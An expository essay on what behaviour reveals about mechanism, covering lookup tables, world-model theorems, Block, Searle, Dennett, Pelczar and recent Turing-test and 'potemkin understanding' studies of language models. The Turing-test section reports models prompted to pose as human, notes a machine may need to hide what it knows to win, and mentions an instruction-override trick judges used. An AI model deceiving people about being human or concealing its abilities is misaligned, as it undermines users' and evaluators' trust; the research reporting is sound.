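Readings can be evidence against a mechanism that was unlikely to produce them. A lookup table filled with random entries would have about a one-in-a-million chance of giving the right parity for twenty different histories. Twenty correct readings are therefore strong evidence against a random table, but no evidence against a table copied from a toggle box, which would also give the correct readings.

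### Theories that fit the same observations

Scientists face this problem with theories about things that nobody can see. Isaac Newton believed in an absolute space that is always at rest. But his laws predict the same motions whether the solar system as a whole is at rest in absolute space or drifts through it at a constant speed. Each speed gives a different theory, and no observation could favour one over another.

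The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used this example in *The Scientific Image* (1980) to argue that scientists need not choose. They can accept a theory, use it and build on it while believing only that it is right about everything observable. He counted the moons of Jupiter as observable because an astronaut could go and look at them, but he did not count electrons. By that standard the wheel and the coil in Ashby's covered machines are observable too, so his view doesn't require anyone to suspend belief about them. But an observer who will never lift the cover is in much the same position as a physicist wondering about absolute space.

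Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied to this kind of argument in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). They pointed out that scientists use instruments and background assumptions to derive predictions from a theory. Because both change, two theories that make the same predictions today may make different ones later.

Laudan and Leplin also denied that theories with the same observable consequences must have the same support. A theory's consequences don't always support it. They imagined a television preacher who claims that reading scripture brings on puberty, and who cites 1,000 boys who began reading it at seven and had all reached puberty by sixteen. Evidence can also support a claim that doesn't predict it. Magnetism in old rocks supports the theory that continents drift. That theory implies that regions once had different climates, so the magnetism also supports the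 claim about climates, even though that claim implies nothing about magnetism.

In Bayesian terms, the rocks change the odds before anyone compares the theories' own predictions, much as the warehouse's stock does. So Laudan and Leplin were right that equivalent theories can differ in support, but the difference has to come from something other than their shared predictions.

André Kukla objected that anyone can construct a rival to a theory by claiming that all its observable consequences are true but the theory itself is false. Laudan and Leplin dismissed such rivals as logical tricks. People who take them more seriously usually reject them as needlessly complicated. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed an exact way to favour simplicity by halving a program's starting probability for each extra bit of length. A program 20 bits longer than its rival starts with odds of about a million to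 one against it.

But a program's length depends on the language. A language with a one-word command for the longer program would make it the shorter one. Changing the language can alter lengths only by a limited amount, but that amount may be larger than the difference between the two programs. Van Fraassen had a more basic objection, that simplicity makes a theory easier to use but not more likely to be true.

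The philosopher of science Elliott Sober has argued that simplicity counts as evidence only when background facts make it relevant. This seems right for mechanisms. A manufacturer who wants to save money will probably leave out spare memory, but evolution often produces roundabout designs. An anatomist who assumed the simplest wiring would be wrong about a nerve that connects the brain to the larynx in mammals. It runs down into the chest, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour that adds several metres in a giraffe. Mammals inherited the route from fishlike ancestors, in which it was direct.

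### Too small to be a table

Limited resources can rule out a mechanism without any general preference for simplicity. A complete lookup table for adding two ten-digit numbers needs an entry for each pair, or 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ entries. Each sum takes about 35 bits, so even a table that lists only the sums in order would fill about 440 million terabytes. A one-megabyte program that adds every pair correctly therefore can't be using such a table, but it could add digit by digit, which takes only a few hundred bytes of code.

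Nobody could test all 10²⁰ pairs, but *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post on LessWrong, explains why far fewer are enough. A table must contain an entry for every question it has answered. If n questions and their n answers are all different, the table needs 2n different entries, and even the most compact code for them takes at least

2n · log₂(2n) bits

A megabyte is 8 million bits, so about 214,000 correct answers are enough to rule out a table in a one-megabyte program.

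Testing with random questions is much faster. A table that fits in a megabyte holds fewer than 230,000 sums, which cover about one pair in 440 trillion. So if the tester chooses pairs at random after the programmer has finished, even the first correct answer is strong evidence against a table.

Both arguments rely on knowing the program's length, which its answers don't reveal. The post emphasises that a table with enough space can match any finite record of answers. But knowing a little about a system's insides is often enough to set a useful limit on its size. A human brain has far fewer than 10²⁰ synapses, so people who can add any two ten-digit numbers haven't memorised all the sums. The same limit would rule out the table of whole conversations that the philosopher Ned Block imagined.

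Ruling out one large table leaves many possible mechanisms. The post's author acknowledges that the program might compute a different function that happens to agree on the tested questions. The program might also combine a small table with a rule, as children do when they learn addition at school by memorising the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. Several readers brought up hybrids like this, and one thought that which algorithm a program uses almost always matters more than whether it is a table.

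### Common origin

Two systems that inherited a mechanism from the same source will probably share it. Human and octopus eyes evolved separately, though both have a lens and a retina and produce sharp images. In a human eye, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which causes a blind spot. An octopus's nerve fibres leave from behind the retina, so it has no blind spot, and it would be a mistake to infer one from its similar vision. Light also reduces the signal from a vertebrate's light-sensitive cells but increases the signal from an octopus's.

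The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had only simple patches of light-sensitive cells. Human and octopus lens eyes evolved separately. The same inference from humans to trout or eagles would have been correct, because vertebrates inherited the arrangement of their retinas from a common ancestor. Humans and octopuses do share one part of the mechanism, a family of light-detecting proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor had.

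Systems with separate origins can have the same mechanism. Fish and octopuses both have ball-shaped lenses that bend light most strongly at the centre and gradually less towards the edge. A uniform ball would blur the image, and there are few other ways to focus light well under water, so both lineages evolved the same solution.

A common origin also doesn't help if only the behaviour was copied. IBM's System/360 computers came on the market in 1965, and other manufacturers built machines that could run the same programs. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij use these clones in *Modern Alchemy* to show how little matching behaviour reveals about the inside. The American company RCA advertised that its version looked similar to IBM's from the outside but was quite different internally. The Soviet Union and its allies produced their first clone in 1971, and a later model, the ES-1040, combined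 instruction-processing features that no single IBM model had.

### Neural networks as models of the brain

Guest and her co-authors mainly discuss research that compares artificial neural networks with brains. They contrast computers with porcelain, which Europeans spent centuries trying to reproduce. Each property that a potter's sample shared with Chinese porcelain, such as whiteness, hardness or translucence, made it more likely that he had found the same substance. But a network that recognises objects as well as people do may still work in a completely different way. They argue that anyone who thinks of the mind as a computer has to accept this, because infinitely many mechanisms can perform the same computation.

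They make the same objection when researchers find that a network's activity correlates with brain recordings. Two identical laptops can show different pictures on their screens, while a laptop and a tiny single-board computer can play the same video. Guest and colleagues conclude that, for people who think of the mind as a computer, correlations are irrelevant and misleading.

The argument is strong against inferring mechanism from performance alone, but it goes too far in dismissing brain recordings. These recordings add new outputs to the interface, and one mechanism may predict them better than another. Infinitely many mechanisms are possible, but they need not be equally probable. Still, a correlation supports a proposed mechanism only if rival mechanisms would probably have produced a weaker correlation, so researchers need to compare the rivals too.

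### The good regulator theorem

The lenses of fish and octopuses are alike because few other designs can perform the same task. Researchers have tried to generalise this with several theorems, which state that any system that performs well enough must have a certain structure.

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to the state of another system, such as a controller that heats a greenhouse in cold weather and turns on a fan in hot weather. They assumed that each state of the weather has a fixed probability and that the weather and the response together determine the outcome. They called a regulator optimal if it made the outcome vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy.

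Suppose either a gas heater or an electric heater can bring a greenhouse to 20°C in cold weather, and a fan can do so in hot weather. A controller that tosses a coin to choose a heater in cold weather is optimal, but so is one that always chooses the gas heater. Conant and Ashby proved that in the simplest optimal regulators, as in the second controller, the state of the system determines the response. They called such a regulator a model of the system.

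To prove this, they first showed that all the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. If two responses led to different outcomes, the regulator could make its outcomes less varied overall by using one of them more often, so it wouldn't be optimal. We can therefore keep one response for each state and discard the rest without affecting the outcome.

Conant and Ashby acknowledged that an optimal regulator need not be a model, since the coin-tossing controller is optimal but isn't a model. Their theorem is only that such exceptions are unnecessarily complex. They nevertheless concluded that the brain must form models of its environment insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival.

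That conclusion depends on a very weak sense of "model". If a greenhouse in a cave stays at 20°C whatever the weather, a controller that never does anything is optimal, and it counts as a model under the theorem because its response is a constant function of the state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, identifies such constant policies as a pitfall of the theorem. A controller that kept the greenhouse at 60°C and killed the plants would also be optimal, since the temperature wouldn't vary. A model in this sense is only a relation between states and responses, so a lookup table with two rows, one for cold weather and one for hot, qualifies.

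In 2021 the AI researcher John Wentworth proposed a stronger version of the good regulator theorem. His regulator receives information about the system first and learns only later which of many goals it must achieve. If the goals are varied enough and its memory holds nothing unnecessary, the memory must contain exactly what the information implies about the probabilities of the system's states. Such a memory is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, but the theorem still assumes that the memory is minimal.

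### World models in general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also used success at many goals. Their agent is a rule that chooses an action from the goal and everything that has happened so far. They assumed that the agent can see the complete state of its environment and doesn't choose at random. The environment has finitely many states, each of which the agent can reach from any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change. The agent must also be competent enough that, for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

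They proved that anyone who knows how such an agent would act on every goal can estimate how its environment works. If P is the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 30% of the time. An observer tells the robot to push the door 100 times and to choose one of two goals before it starts, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The robot has a better chance with the first goal if k is 40 and with the second if k is 20. As k increases, a highly competent robot will switch from the second goal to the first when k is close to 30, so the observer can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time.

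If δ is 0.1, the error for the door is at most about 0.07 for goals with 101 steps and 0.007 for goals with 10,001. But an agent can do well without knowing much about rare events. If an action has a particular effect once in a thousand times, the error bound for 101 steps is nearly five times that probability.

Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing useful about mechanism follows from the behaviour of agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know only which of two levers is more likely to work. It will choose the same one whether their chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%, so its choice doesn't reveal those chances.

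The theorem shows that the agent contains a world model in the sense that its behaviour determines an approximate model of the environment. Any other system with the same behaviour contains one in the same sense, including an enormous lookup table with an action for every history and goal. The theorem doesn't show that any part of the agent stores the probabilities or uses them to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" ambiguous and notes that one can view even a rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing such a model.

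*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and agents that choose at random. For random agents, δ must be less than one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two options for the door would succeed half the time on average, at least half as often as the best choice would, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

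### What low regret requires

Richens and colleagues require competence on every goal up to a certain length, whereas Nayebi requires only a good average over a chosen set of tests. In each test, the agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will have a certain result. Regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate.

If the result has a 90% chance of happening, always betting against it gives a regret of 1 − 0.1/0.9, or about 89%. If it has a 51% chance, the regret is only about 4%. An agent with low average regret must therefore get most of the clear-cut bets right, but it can still get nearly even ones wrong.

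It follows that an agent needs memory to do well at some tasks. Suppose a robot stands in one of two corridors that look identical. The door ahead is unlocked 90% of the time in one corridor and 10% of the time in the other. If the robot's memory is the same in both, it will make the same bet about the door in both and do badly in at least one. A robot with low enough regret must therefore remember something about how it got there. This argument extends the proof that a parity box needs at least one bit of memory, so that it also covers agents that make mistakes and act at random.

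Nayebi also describes what an observer can't learn from the bets. An agent that always bets on the more likely result will behave the same way whether that result has a 60% or a 90% chance. An observer can recover the probability by offering the agent a choice between betting on the result and entering lotteries with known chances of winning, and finding where the agent switches. Even complete knowledge of what each action would do isn't generally enough to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion, as in the headache pill example.

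Nayebi also proves that two agents with regret close to zero on the same tests must divide up their histories in the same way, provided neither memory makes any distinction the tests don't require. One agent's memory is then a relabelling of the other's. This would justify inferring internal organisation from behaviour, but low regret doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. The tally box, for example, makes no mistakes about parity but remembers far more than it needs. The theorem also covers only the distinctions in memory, not how either agent computes with them.

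### Predicting an agent in a new setting

If an agent's behaviour does not fully reveal its model of the world, it also does not fully reveal what the agent would do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much an observer can still predict. They assumed that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best according to an internal causal model, and that it is "grounded", meaning that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the setting where it has been observed. The model is a mathematical description of the agent's choices, and the agent need not contain anything that resembles it.

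In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Blood pressure, which is either at level 0 or at level 1, also affects recovery. The observer knows these results for all patients:

| | Level 1, recovered | Level 1, not recovered | Level 0, recovered | Level 0, not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Treatment B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

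Overall, 60% of patients recover with B and 40% with A, so the AI chooses B. Now suppose it has to treat patients who take a second drug that keeps everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The 40% of patients who would have been at level 1 anyway contribute 20 percentage points to B's overall advantage. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at level 1. At one extreme, A would cure all of them and B none, and at the other, the reverse. B's overall advantage could therefore be anything from −40 to +80 points. Since the AI may believe any figure in that range, the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

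With different figures, he could. If 80% of patients had already been at level 1, with A curing half of them and B all of them, those patients would put B 40 points ahead overall. The remaining 20% could reduce this lead to 20 points but not reverse it, so the AI would certainly choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of test is exact. If it fails to rule out a decision, some possible internal model fits everything the observer has seen and makes that decision the best one. Observing the agent in more settings can narrow the range of possibilities.

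If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the observer can't rule out any decision. The same is true if the agent may be pursuing a goal other than the one the observer measures, and the observer doesn't know how the two goals are related. If he knows that the goals usually agree, he can again set limits, though wider ones.

An agent's behaviour only partly reveals its beliefs about harm. In the sense Bellot and colleagues use, treatment B harms a patient who would have recovered with A but doesn't recover with B. If we know only that the agent expects 60% of patients to recover with B and 40% with A, it might believe that B harms nobody or that it harms as many as 40% of patients.

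Beliefs about fairness are harder to infer. On one definition, a decision is fair to someone if the result would have been just as good had that person belonged to another group, such as the other sex. Suppose 70% of the women who receive a treatment recover. The AI might believe that none of those who recovered would have done so as men, that all the treated women would have recovered as men, or that sex makes no difference. Whatever the recovery rate, the AI's behaviour is compatible with believing that its decisions are perfectly fair and with believing that they are very unfair.

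## Intelligence and understanding

An observer may be sure that an agent is intelligent even without being able to tell what it believes about fairness. People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, without examining their brains. If intelligence is an invariant property, a machine that behaves exactly like an intelligent person must also be intelligent.

### The imitation game

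In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. The judge cannot see or hear either of them but can raise almost any subject. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing, and proposed asking instead how well a machine could do in this game.

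Turing accepted that a machine could lose the imitation game and still do something that deserved to be called thinking, if its thinking was so different from human thought that judges spotted it at once. He argued that nobody needed to worry about this possibility if a machine did play well. He agreed that consciousness was mysterious and did not claim to have explained it. Some people objected that only the machine itself could know whether it was thinking. Turing replied that the same is true of other people, and that we politely assume they all think.

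Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He offered this figure only as a forecast, though people often treat it as the pass mark.

### Block's machine

Ned Block tried to show that a system can converse well without being intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he first improved Turing's test so that his objection would apply to the best version of it. Because a simple program can fool a careless judge, he removed the judge. His version defines intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He wrote "capacity" because a spy who plays dumb is able to reply sensibly but has no tendency to.

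The word "sensible" is a weak point in the definition. In a later chapter, which edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines* uses as a reading, Block complained that defining intelligence by sensible replies defines one mental notion in terms of another. But his main argument grants the definition this word and attacks it anyway:

1. A conversation of limited length, say an hour of typing, can go in only finitely many ways.
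2. A machine could therefore store a sensible reply for every point in every such conversation, and do nothing but look replies up.
3. This machine would have the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone typed during the hour.
4. It would have no more intelligence than a toaster.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.

In one version, the programmers choose each reply by imagining what a particular aunt would say. If they imagine correctly, the aunt and the machine are behaviourally equivalent for an hour of typed conversation. The aunt is intelligent and, by premise 4, the machine isn't, so two systems can behave identically at that interface and differ in intelligence. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. Psychologism rules out some mechanisms but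 doesn't require an intelligent machine to work like a brain.

One reply is that nobody could build the machine, because its table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't refute Block, since a machine nobody could build can still show that a property isn't invariant. But the table is not a counterexample to the narrower claim that any machine we could actually build would be intelligent if it conversed like a person.

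Another reply is that the machine runs out of responses after an hour, just as the table box goes wrong at the twenty-first symbol. But the programmers can make the table as long as they like. A table covering eighty years of conversation would last as long as most people do, and it is hard to see why the extra length would make the machine intelligent.

Block said that any intelligence in the replies belonged to the programmers. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami used this point against him in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He agreed that the machine isn't intelligent but attributed this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The machine is like a suitor who woos a woman with poetry that a friend whispers to him, and the wit in his words is the friend's.

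This saves the link between behaviour and intelligence only if "behaviour" includes where the words came from. A transcript doesn't record that history, so two machines could produce the same typed text and still differ in intelligence. Intelligence would depend on origin, just as whether Swampman has thoughts depends on his origin in Davidson's view. Chance could also have filled the table, however improbably. The machine would then have no programmers whose intelligence could explain its replies, but it would still only look them up.

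### The Chinese Room

John Searle, another American philosopher, had published a similar case in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, and people pass him questions written in Chinese. He follows an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to write down, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand any of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

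Searle's claim is stronger than Block's. Block's argument leaves open the possibility that the right kind of program would be intelligent, but Searle's rulebook could describe any program, even one that copied a Chinese speaker's brain step by step. If Searle is right, two systems can behave identically and run the same program while only one of them understands.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Nobody expects a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain to understand Chinese either. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and left the room, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

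Defenders of the systems reply say that there would now be two systems in one body. If someone asked the man in English what he had just been discussing, he would have no idea, but he could answer the same question well in Chinese. So when he sincerely says "I don't understand Chinese", he is describing only one of the two systems. Searle thought this absurd, but his story shows only that a system can behave like a Chinese speaker when one of its parts doesn't understand Chinese. Chinese speakers also have parts that don't understand Chinese.

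### Dennett's two boxes

Daniel Dennett, who defended the systems reply, wrote a fable, *Two Black Boxes* (2010), about what an investigator can miss by looking only at the parts. A copper wire connects box A, which has two buttons, to box B, which has a red, a green and an amber light. In billions of trials, button *a* always makes the red light flash and button *b* always makes the green light flash.

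Scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends 10,000 bits to box B, in a different pattern every time. If they change even one bit, the amber light usually flashes instead. They open both boxes and find ordinary computers of different makes, running different programs. They can trace every step from a particular string to a particular light. But they can't find anything that the "red" strings have in common, and the only way to predict which light a new string will trigger is to run it through box B or work through the program by hand.

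Then the builders explain how the boxes work. Each box contains a large database of facts and a program that draws conclusions from them. Button *a* makes box A send an English sentence that is true according to its database, and button *b* makes it send a false one. Box B translates the sentence into its own code and checks it against its own database. It flashes red for true, green for false and amber for anything that isn't proper English. With this explanation, anyone can produce a string that makes box B flash red, for example by encoding a sentence saying that whales can't fly.

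Dennett accepted that some description in terms of bits must pick out exactly the red strings, but he thought it would be too long and obscure to use. Only words like "true" and "false" give a short description that people can use to make new predictions. The two programs have little in common step by step, but they share a pattern that people can see only by describing them in terms of meaning. The pattern isn't perfect, since some of the "facts" in the databases are wrong, but nobody has a better description.

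Some philosophers in Dennett's fable object that the boxes' signals have only imitation meaning. The builders ask whether it would be different if they had sat inside the boxes and answered by hand. Dennett thought it would not, because a brain also turns signals into other signals by steps that don't depend on what the signals mean.

The fable gives good reason to think that descriptions in terms of meaning can be indispensable, but it less clearly shows which systems understand anything. If someone replaced box B with an enormous table that gave the right light for every sequence of strings, the same descriptions would be just as useful. Whether such a description helps us predict a system is therefore an invariant property. Someone who thinks that understanding consists in having the pattern these descriptions capture has to say that the table understands English, while Block would say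 that the scientists had learned only how to predict it.

### A brain made of spreadsheets

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* (2026), the philosopher Michael Pelczar argues that any system with the same inputs and outputs as a human brain has the same beliefs, desires and intelligence, whatever lies in between. He is willing to accept that a lookup table can think. His inputs and outputs cover much more than typed text. The inputs are the states of the brain's sensory neurons, and the outputs are the states of its motor neurons. He doesn't use the body's movements as outputs because a completely paralysed person can still think.

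Pelczar describes a version of Block's machine for this interface. Surgeons remove a person's brain and connect the body by radio to a computer that runs a huge Excel workbook. Each sheet has three columns. The computer finds the current state of the senses in the first column, sends the body the signal in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. With only one sheet, the same input would always produce the same output, so the person could never learn. With enough sheets, the body behaves just as it would have with its brain. According to Pelczar, the most common view among philosophers is that the result would be mindless, but he thinks it would have the same mind as before.

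He gives two arguments for this. First, beliefs and desires are the direct causes of intelligent behaviour, and so are the brain's input-output properties, so beliefs and desires are input-output properties. Second, natural selection favoured brains mainly for what they made bodies do, and affected their internal wiring mainly as a means to that end. Since brains evolved mainly for intelligence, memory and planning, these too must be a matter of inputs and outputs.

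An obvious objection to the causal argument is that dispositions don't produce behaviour. When the toggle box reads "odd" after three 1s, the cause is the stored bit, not the box's disposition to read "odd". Pelczar can accept this, because he says that a particular belief might be an internal state of the brain, so long as its input-output properties are what make it a belief. But whether those properties are what make it a belief is the point in dispute. He admits that both arguments fail if there are good reasons to think that intelligence also requires certain kinds of wiring, and he considers several proposed reasons.

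David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that the workbook is static. Somebody has written everything in it beforehand, whereas a person's earlier thoughts help to produce later ones. Pelczar answers that the sheet now open depends on everything that has happened so far. He then imagines a demon who writes down in advance everything a person's brain could ever do, which wouldn't stop the person from thinking. Pelczar says the person would still be thinking even if the brain couldn't change by itself and the demon moved it from each state to the next by consulting his notebook. That last step is doubtful, because a brain moved this way is very like Block's machine, and anyone who finds the machine mindless can say the same of the brain.

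The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially, and Block's machine doesn't avoid them. Pelczar replies that the workbook may think inefficiently, just as warm-blooded animals control their temperature but use more energy than cold-blooded ones to do it. The comparison works if thinking, like temperature control, depends only on the result, but Newell and Simon would say that thinking depends on how a system reaches the result.

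Pelczar also discusses surgery that changes a brain's internal state but not its outputs. In one example, part of a woman's brain is in one state when she believes it will rain and in another when she believes it won't. A surgeon switches that part to its other state and simultaneously rewires its connections so that nothing else in her brain changes. Pelczar holds that her belief stays the same. This is plausible, since a technician who flipped the toggle box's bit and also reversed the wire to the dial would leave the box reporting the same parity. But people who think wiring matters can agree, because the part still plays the same role and only the state that stands for each belief has changed.

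In a case modelled on the Chinese Room, engineers place one person's brain inside a device that has the inputs and outputs of somebody else's brain. He answers that there would be two thinkers, one inside the other, which is close to the systems reply.

Pelczar and Block agree on what the workbook would do. Whether it is intelligent depends on whether "intelligent" describes what a system can do or how it does it. A machine can play chess, for example, without thinking strategically. If the word describes what a system can do, two systems that behave identically are equally intelligent, provided the interface is wide enough to show the relevant abilities. Block's machine is a counterexample to this if the word describes how a system does it. We can't conclude much about present chatbots from either answer, because their typed replies cover only a small part of Pelczar's interface. Pelczar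 doesn't think anyone can yet judge whether existing language models are thinkers.

### Turing tests with language models

Block's machine matches a person because he stipulated that it does. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first results released in 2025) examines how closely real machines match people. In the study, 126 students and 158 online workers played Turing's game. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The median length of the 1,023 games was eight messages.

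Some of the language models received only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also received a persona, that of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak opponent. The table shows how often judges took the machine for the person:

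| Machine | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if judges did no better than chance at identifying the person, and both models with personas passed. Turing's forecast was easier to satisfy, since it required only that judges be right no more than 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 met that threshold even without a persona, with judges right 64% of the time.

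A machine that judges couldn't tell from a person would win half its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so the judges must have noticed a difference and misread it. Reversing all their verdicts would have correctly identified the person in 73% of the games. GPT-4.5 fooled the judges very well, but it didn't behave identically to a person during the five-minute games.

Longer conversations didn't help the judges much. Jones and Bergen ran another 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that judges took GPT-5 for the person 59% of the time, LLaMa-3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%.

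These results may have little to do with intelligence. Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for making a chatbot ignore its instructions. Some correctly picked the person because that person didn't know something, so a machine may have to hide what it knows to win. The same GPT-4.5 also did twice as well with a persona as without one, but a paragraph about slang is unlikely to have made it twice as intelligent. Bergen told Dolan that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

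In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which is less common in training data. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for posing as a Finn and told it how long the human's answers were, so that length wouldn't give it away. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

The researchers decided beforehand that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. But as with the generic drugs, failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. With only 36 games, judges who would be right about two-thirds of the time in the long run could have produced this result.

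Judges could also have used some differences that the average doesn't show. In 23 cases, judges gave colloquial Finnish as their reason for thinking a reply was human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. Judges who relied on what they knew about the limits of language models were right more often than wrong. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the result of a Turing test depends partly on what judges believe machines can do. Other versions of the test have had different results. Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-party tests in which judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

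### Exams written for people

Developers also give language models exams that were meant for people. If a model and a student give the same good answers on a game theory exam, the two are known to match only on that exam. Inferring that the model understands game theory because the student does is transfer from the student to the model.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a short exam can be enough to test a person's understanding of a concept. There are endless ways to misunderstand a concept, but people tend to misunderstand it in only a few. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and write haikus with the same error. A few well-chosen questions can therefore expose every common mistake.

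To make this exact, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule *f* that marks each relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. Let *f\** be the correct rule and F the set of rules that people actually use. A **keystone** is a minimal set of questions S such that

if *f* is in F and agrees with *f\** on every question in S, then *f* = *f\**

A person who answers a keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model might use a rule outside F, agree with *f\** throughout S and go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. The exam is valid for models if their possible misunderstandings are the same as people's. (It would be enough if every misunderstanding a model could have were also a human one.)

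An exam therefore relies on an assumption about how people make mistakes, much as the W-method relies on an assumed limit on the number of states. Without the assumption about mistakes, a good exam score predicts only a good score on more questions of the same kind, just as a good score on held-out data predicts only a good score on more data of the same kind.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, treating a correct definition as the main sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify, write and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks, and about 28% of their classifications were wrong. The reported classification rate is 55%, on a scale where 100% means no better than guessing.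 In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB poem rhymes alternate lines, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

Making the exam longer, by requiring several correct classifications as well as a definition, only slightly improved the prediction of how a model would do on further questions.

The researchers also tested whether each model's answers were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, the average was 0.22, with o3-mini at 0.03 and GPT-4o at 0.64. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The average error was 0.62 on the same scale, which means about 31% of the grades were wrong. The researchers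 call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also mark its own wrong answers as correct.

Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o were by far the least consistent in the first test but among the three best in the second, so it is unclear whether both tests measure the same weakness.

The bigger gap in the evidence is that the researchers didn't measure how people do on these tasks. They give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. The rhyme example is convincing, but others are less clear-cut. For psychological biases, models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts supplied the correct answers. Plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with an expert about whether a stranger's post is an example of it. If so, a correct definition doesn't prove understanding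 in people either, and a model that gives one and then misclassifies a post may be making a mistake that people make too.

The definition of potemkin understanding also counts any wrong answer after a correct keystone as a misunderstanding. By that standard, Kripke's man who sometimes forgets to carry a digit doesn't understand addition. To separate slips from misunderstandings, researchers would need to check whether a model's errors persist when it repeats the task or has a chance to correct itself. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may make fewer errors of either kind. But a lower error rate on the same tasks wouldn't show that the remaining errors were ones people make.

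## Consciousness

Whether a machine understands haikus depends partly on what people mean by "understand", but whether it can feel pain seems to be a different kind of question. Someone with a toothache would feel it whatever anyone meant by "pain". Philosophers call a system conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, and by its experience they mean what being that system is like.

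Nobody can observe another person's experience, so researchers rely mainly on what people report. In one common experiment, a screen briefly shows an arrow and then a second arrow that masks it. If the second comes soon enough, people say they didn't see the first. But they still identify the direction of the second arrow faster when the first pointed the same way, so the first must have affected their brains. Researchers can then compare brain activity when people report seeing the first arrow with brain activity when they don't.

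If experience is an invariant property, any machine that behaves exactly like a conscious person is also conscious. Some of the best-known theories of consciousness imply that such a machine could lack consciousness.

### The unfolding argument

A network is recurrent if its connections form loops, so that signals from one part can eventually affect that part again. In a feedforward network, signals travel in only one direction. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, signals first sweep forward through the brain's visual areas without any experience, and experience begins when later areas send signals back.

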